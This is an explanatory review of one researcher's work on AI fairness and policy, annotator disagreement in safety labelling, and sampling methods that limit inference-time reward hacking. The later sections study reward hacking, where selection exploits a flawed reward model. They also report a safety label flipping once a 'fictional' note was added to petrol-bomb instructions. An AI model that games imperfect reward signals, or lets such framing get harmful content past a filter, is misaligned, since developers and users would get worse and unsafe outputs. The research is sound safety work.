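An MPR score means little without a defensible reference population, which the mathematics does not supply. In the retrieval paper, Oesterling and colleagues call the choice of dataset and attributes "an inherently social and political choice made by humans". They warn that any bias in the reference will pass into the results, and that a company could cite a good score as proof of fairness while its system still did harm. They recommend that developers build and check reference datasets with the people the system serves, but do not say who should decide when those people disagree.

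Jung and colleagues add that historical data may contain the biases a developer wants to remove, so historical accuracy can conflict with fairer representation. Their ENIAC test illustrates this difficulty because it relies on Google's image search, and the earlier paper had used image search results for "CEO" as an example of bias.

Both teams used FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race, gender and age, for most experiments. It was convenient for testing a method, but it fixes the categories in advance, and the retrieval paper acknowledges that the datasets have no multiracial labels.

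### Putting the AI Bill of Rights into practice

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. According to *Visual Privacy* (2023), a paper on video analytics in shops, the Blueprint is not legally binding but shows that the executive branch recognised new responsibilities around AI. President Biden's later executive order on AI built on the Blueprint. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the Blueprint's main link to federal policy.

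Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, tried to turn its principles into technical advice. This working paper, written with Lakkaraju and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, is the fullest statement of policy views that Oesterling has signed. It takes the five principles in turn, matching each to existing methods and listing problems that research has not solved:

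| Principle | Methods | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consulting affected people, training against attacks, outside audits | False statements by generative models, detecting deepfakes |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Balancing data, fairness penalties, correcting outputs | Choosing between equally accurate models that treat the same person differently |
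| Data privacy | Collecting less data, adding noise, unlearning | Loss of accuracy, few unlearning guarantees for large neural networks |
| Notice and explanation | Simple models, explanations of complex ones after the fact | Explanations that misstate the model's reasons |
| Human alternatives and fallback | Letting users choose a person, models that defer when unsure | How the option of a human changes the way people use a system |

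Some of this advice depends on judgement. The authors show how definitions of fairness diverge using the example of a company filling four managerial jobs from applicants spread evenly across four age groups. Demographic parity, which compares selection rates, requires one hire from each group. Equality of opportunity gives one age group two of the jobs if half of the qualified applicants belong to it. The authors advise developers to choose a definition that suits the use and the people affected, and say that optimising a fairness measure does not by itself make a system fair.

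The principles can also conflict. Checking for discrimination requires data on race or gender that privacy rules discourage collecting. Deletion requests concentrated in one group can make a model unfair, a problem that *Fair Machine Unlearning* addresses. Deletion can also invalidate an earlier explanation, so its advice on how to get a loan might no longer apply after a person has followed it. Explanations can help an attacker reconstruct a model or its training data. Even wrong explanations can make people trust an automated decision too much to ask for human review.

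Oesterling and colleagues recommend testing for conflicts between the principles and disclosing them, so that people can decide whether to use a system. They do not rank the principles. Disclosure helps someone choosing an app more than it helps a defendant whose judge consults a risk score, one of the paper's examples, because the defendant has no say in which system the court uses.

The paper's recommendations for practitioners, researchers and policy makers are fairly clear, although it doesn't list them by audience as its subtitle might suggest. Practitioners should consult affected people before building a system, keep monitoring it after release and publish how it performs for different groups. If they offer unlearning, they should state whether it is exact or approximate. A provider whose system fails an outside audit should tell all its users and fix or, if necessary, withdraw the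 system. Researchers should work on the unsolved problems. The main recommendation for policy makers is a standard format for reports on AI systems, which the authors say will need "regulation and enforcement" before providers adopt it.

### The Regulatable ML workshop

The Regulatable ML workshop at NeurIPS, whose first edition Lakkaraju helped organise, brings together researchers and policy specialists to discuss these questions. Its organisers want to work out how to turn regulatory policies into algorithms and how to handle possible tensions between regulatory principles.

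The workshop's Regulatable ML (2023) site lists Oesterling in a table of names and affiliations that resembles the following year's list of reviewers, so Oesterling probably reviewed submissions in 2023. The Regulatable ML (2024) site names Oesterling as one of five student organisers, alongside Bhalla, and as a reviewer. Lakkaraju and Jiaqi Ma, both co-authors of the unlearning paper, were on the core organising team. The 2024 meeting took place in Vancouver on 15 December, with talks on checking compliance with the EU's AI Act and on proving that a decision tree is fair without revealing the model. The closing panel included members of the American and Canadian AI safety institutes.

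## Modelling safety annotators and limiting reward hacking

Developers often make language models safer by collecting labels on their outputs and training reward models or filters on those labels. The annotators who supply the labels, whether people or language models, often disagree, and a reward model trained on their labels will contain errors. Oesterling's recent work deals with both problems.

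### Why annotators disagree

A safety policy is the written set of rules that says which AI outputs count as unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues give three reasons why annotators following the same policy may label an output differently:

| Cause | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Task error | Judging the user's question when the task was to judge the model's reply | Better training and quality control |
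| Ambiguous policy | A ban on "offensive language" that doesn't cover quoting it in a lesson | Clearer wording |
| Differing values | People from different backgrounds disagreeing about what is harmful | Deliberation about whose views to include |

The last two overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between people's values.

Developers could ask annotators to explain each label, but this adds work, and people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. Language models' written reasoning is also unreliable. Annotator Policy Models (APMs) instead infer each annotator's implicit rules from the labels alone.

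### How Annotator Policy Models work

An APM is a concept bottleneck model. It first reduces a text to a list of human-readable concepts, and a simple predictor then uses that list to predict whether the annotator would call the text unsafe. People can read the predictor directly because it uses only these concepts.

To build the vocabulary, the researchers had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of user prompts and model replies. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. An embedding model then compared each text with each concept and marked about ten concepts per text as present.

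Oesterling had also worked on sparse autoencoders, but the team decided against using one here. A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn every concept a model represents, which takes more data and computation, and someone must then pick out the few concepts that matter for safety. Because the team had a specific task in mind, choosing relevant concepts from the start was simpler.

The concepts should record only what a text mentions and leave the judgement to the annotator's APM, but the vocabulary includes "harm", "unacceptability" and "offensive content", which already involve judgement. An APM that relies on "offensive content" doesn't show what the annotator finds offensive.

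Both versions of the predictor treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. Non-negative logistic regression gives each concept a weight of zero or more:

probability of "unsafe" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + sum of the weights of the concepts present))

The starting value b is negative, so a text with no worrying concepts is classified as safe. As in SpLiCE, the weights cannot be negative, in this case because a rule such as "unsafe because it does not mention food" would make no sense.

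The other version is a list of rules joined by OR, each made of one or more concepts joined by AND. One rule learned from GPT-4o's labels is "substances AND drug consumption methods", which applies to 15.9% of the BeaverTails texts used. The APM would predict "unsafe" for a reply about how people smoke a drug, because it contains both concepts, but the rule would not apply to a reply about cleaning products if it contained only "substances". The APM for Qwen3-4b, a smaller model from Alibaba, has "drug consumption methods" as a rule by itself, so it predicts that Qwen3-4b would reject some texts that GPT-4o would accept.

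The weighted version treats the same pair of concepts in a similar way. For GPT-4o, "substances" has a weight of 1.193 and "drug consumption methods" 0.985. If b were −2, an invented value, the probabilities would be:

| Concepts present | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Substances | 31% |
| Drug consumption methods | 27% |
| Both | 54% |

Some rules probably reflect the dataset more than the annotator. On WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset, the APMs for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b both learned a rule that labels any text about vaccination unsafe. The rule applies to only 0.5% of the texts, and a few examples of misinformation could have produced it.

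### How well APMs predict labels

The team first tested APMs on five language models acting as annotators. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. The table shows how often the APMs predicted the label correctly on texts kept out of training, which for BeaverTails were about drugs and weapons.

| Annotator | BeaverTails, weights | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, weights | WildGuardMix, rules |
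|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2-7b | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4b | 76% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8b | 81% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Dataset's own labels | 90% | 91% | 76% | 77% |

Oesterling and colleagues report an accuracy of over 80% in their abstract, but only five of the twenty results for language models are above that, all on BeaverTails. The rules also miss many unsafe texts. On WildGuardMix, they caught between 48% and 62% of the replies that the language models had labelled unsafe.

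A more direct test used two artificial annotators with known policies. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". They then compared the two APMs and listed the concepts that only one of them used. As expected, Alice's were all about drugs and Bob's were all about weapons, though real annotators are unlikely to differ so clearly.

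The team also checked whether the concepts in an APM actually influence the annotator. GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the APM relied on, and the original annotator labelled them again. The APM and the annotator agreed on most of the edited texts. In one edit, advice on shipping a bomb became advice on shipping a gift. Almost any annotator would accept that change, so it reveals little about one annotator's policy. In another, GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb in place and added a note calling them fictional. As the annotator, GPT-4o then changed its label to safe.

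### What the DICES raters disagreed about

The researchers then studied human raters using DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 raters judged every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings, and safety experts supplied a reference label. The team used 54 concepts for this dataset, including some for the chatbot's behaviour, such as "model: changing the subject". They looked for rules that appeared in a rater's APM but not in the APM trained on the experts' labels.

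Three patterns stood out. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even though the task was to judge the reply, which the authors class as a task error. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected to follow-up questions that invited more discussion of a harmful topic. The authors attribute the last two patterns to ambiguous policy, although a rater might equally hold a considered view that a chatbot should challenge false or hateful claims. The APM shows which replies a rater rejects but not why, a limit the authors acknowledge.

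The team also trained APMs on the majority label within groups defined by age, gender, education and race. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before asking about Mount Everest. A rule found only in the Millennial APM marked this as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Another rule, found among college-educated raters but not those with less education, matched a reply suggesting tea for a cough. The rule required the chatbot to have refused to answer, but this reply gave advice. A small language model had assigned these concepts, so the refusal label may be wrong.

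Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that belonging to a group causes a person's views on safety. They say the results should not be used to predict an individual's views, since each person belongs to several groups whose patterns may conflict. They intend the findings to show where developers should look more closely.

The authors are more critical of majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements. It treats mistakes, unclear rules and differences in values alike, and it can hide minority views. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority had labelled safe. The authors suggest adding those rules to the majority's APM so that the model covers every group's concerns.

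Adding these rules would always make the policy stricter, because an APM's rules can only mark texts as unsafe. The proposal could not represent a group that thinks the majority rejects too many texts, such as frank discussions of sex or drugs. Developers would also need to remove any rules that came from misreading the task before adding the rest. Unlike the proportional representation measures in Oesterling's image work, the proposal does not balance groups against one another.

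### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This requires no retraining, but the system returns that reply even when the reward model has overrated it. A developer can reduce this risk only by generating fewer replies.

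In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling, Lakkaraju and Calmon, in that order, proposed choosing among the n replies at random, with better odds for higher scores:

probability of choosing reply i = e^(rᵢ/λ) ÷ (sum of e^(rⱼ/λ) over all n replies)

Here rᵢ is the reward for reply i, and λ is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the scores matter. For three replies with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are:

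| Temperature λ | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 32.9% | 40.2% |

The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero. As λ grows, it approaches picking a sample at random, which is the same as using the original model.

The formula approximates a known ideal. If a developer wants the highest average reward for a given amount of change to the model, the best solution is to multiply each possible reply's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescale. Doing this exactly would mean adding up over every possible reply. The paper proves that soft best-of-n gets close with a limited number of samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the two distributions, measured by KL divergence, is at most:

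(1/n) × sinh(1/(2λ))²

With ten samples, the limit is about 0.14 when λ is 0.5, but about 550 when λ is 0.1, which is too high to guarantee anything useful. A developer who wants to follow the reward closely therefore needs many more samples. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests on real language models to later work.

### Why more selection can make replies worse

Reward hacking means raising the score from an imperfect reward model while the quality that score is meant to measure falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling, Lakkaraju and Calmon, studies how this happens when a system selects among finished replies.

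They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, a reply may get the top score because the reward model overrated it. A high score usually indicates a better reply when there are only a few to choose from, but as the number grows into the hundreds, the top-scoring reply is increasingly likely to be one the model overrated.

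The paper's toy example shows the effect. Replies have proxy scores x, the scores the developer can see, spread evenly between 0 and 1. True quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so it rises until x is about 0.92 and then drops to zero. Scaled so that the best possible reply has a true quality of 1, the average results of best-of-n are:

| Replies sampled (n) | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
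| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.15 |

With 200 samples the replies are worse than with no selection at all, although the proxy score is almost perfect.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem too broadly, claiming that true quality has at most one turning point as n increases, whatever the relationship between proxy score and quality. Suppose a reply is good only if its proxy score lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.2%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good reply is then 0.8ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 1 − 0.998ⁿ. That is 20% for one sample, 30% for three, 5% for twenty and 86% for a thousand, so there are two turning points. The claim holds for best-of-n when quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases, as in the toy example.

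### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each prompt, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, generates one more reply than that number, and returns the reply with the highest proxy score. With μ at 4, it generates five replies on average, but sometimes two or eight. If proxy scores are evenly spread, the method comes very close to the ideal distribution described above, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007. It can still lead to reward hacking if μ is too high.

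HedgeTune is their method for choosing the setting. It converts proxy scores to percentiles u and finds the point where true quality stops improving. For best-of-n, it looks for the n at which this total is zero:

sum over the sample replies of true reward × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹

The middle factor is positive for the highest-scoring replies and negative for the rest. At n = 12, one more sample would make replies above roughly the 92nd percentile more likely and all others less likely. The total is zero when the gain from the highest-scoring replies equals the loss from the rest, which happens at about n = 12.5 in the toy example.

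HedgeTune therefore needs true rewards for a set of sample replies. The authors suggest getting them once, from a stronger language model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. This is practical when a better judge exists, but that judge's mistakes will carry over into the setting. It helps less with goals that nobody can score reliably. Because the total can be zero at more than one n, it would be safer to calculate the whole curve than to accept the first solution. The authors note that their guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n, where the calculation can be unstable.

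In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy scores at the top of the range. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples.

The other experiment used reward models whose errors arose in training. The team used an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the measure of true quality and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in some cases after reversing 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. The team then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with the reversed labels and with less training data. Where hacking occurred, a suitable temperature kept true reward near its peak as n increased. Some reward models were so poor that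 any selection based on them made replies worse, and the best setting ignored them. In other runs, true reward fell or stayed flat before rising at high n.

These results show how well a small model can stand in for a larger one, and people's own judgements might give different curves. Assuming that label errors are random is also optimistic, because the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot made the same mistake repeatedly, and a reward model could learn to make it too.

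### Later tests by other researchers

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extended HedgeTune from a single setting to a set of weights for combining several models, again chosen with a small sample of true rewards. All three researchers also co-wrote *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested soft best-of-n on simulated robots.

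A verifier scored 75 candidate movements at each step, and the researchers introduced errors into its predictions. When the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly, soft selection raised safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, soft selection raised it only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single temperature was best for every kind of error.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, examined a system that removes replies a safety filter rejects, then returns the remaining reply that a reward model scores highest. The filter will let some unsafe replies through. If the reward model tends to score those highly, generating more replies makes the system more likely to return one. If 1% of all replies were unsafe, passed the filter and outscored every safe reply, the system would return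 an unsafe reply at least 63% of the time when it generated 100 replies and 99% of the time when it generated 500.

In their main experiment, a language model answered 714 harmful prompts, and a separate classifier judged which replies were really unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%, although the replies and the filter were the same. The difference came from how the two reward models ranked the safe and unsafe replies that passed the filter.

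Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how far selection can favour a few high-scoring replies, an approach similar in spirit to soft best-of-n. This caps the harm from a bad reward model, but it cannot remove unsafe replies that the filter has already accepted. It can also make a good reward model less effective. With Skywork and 256 samples, the method returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for picking the top-scoring reply.
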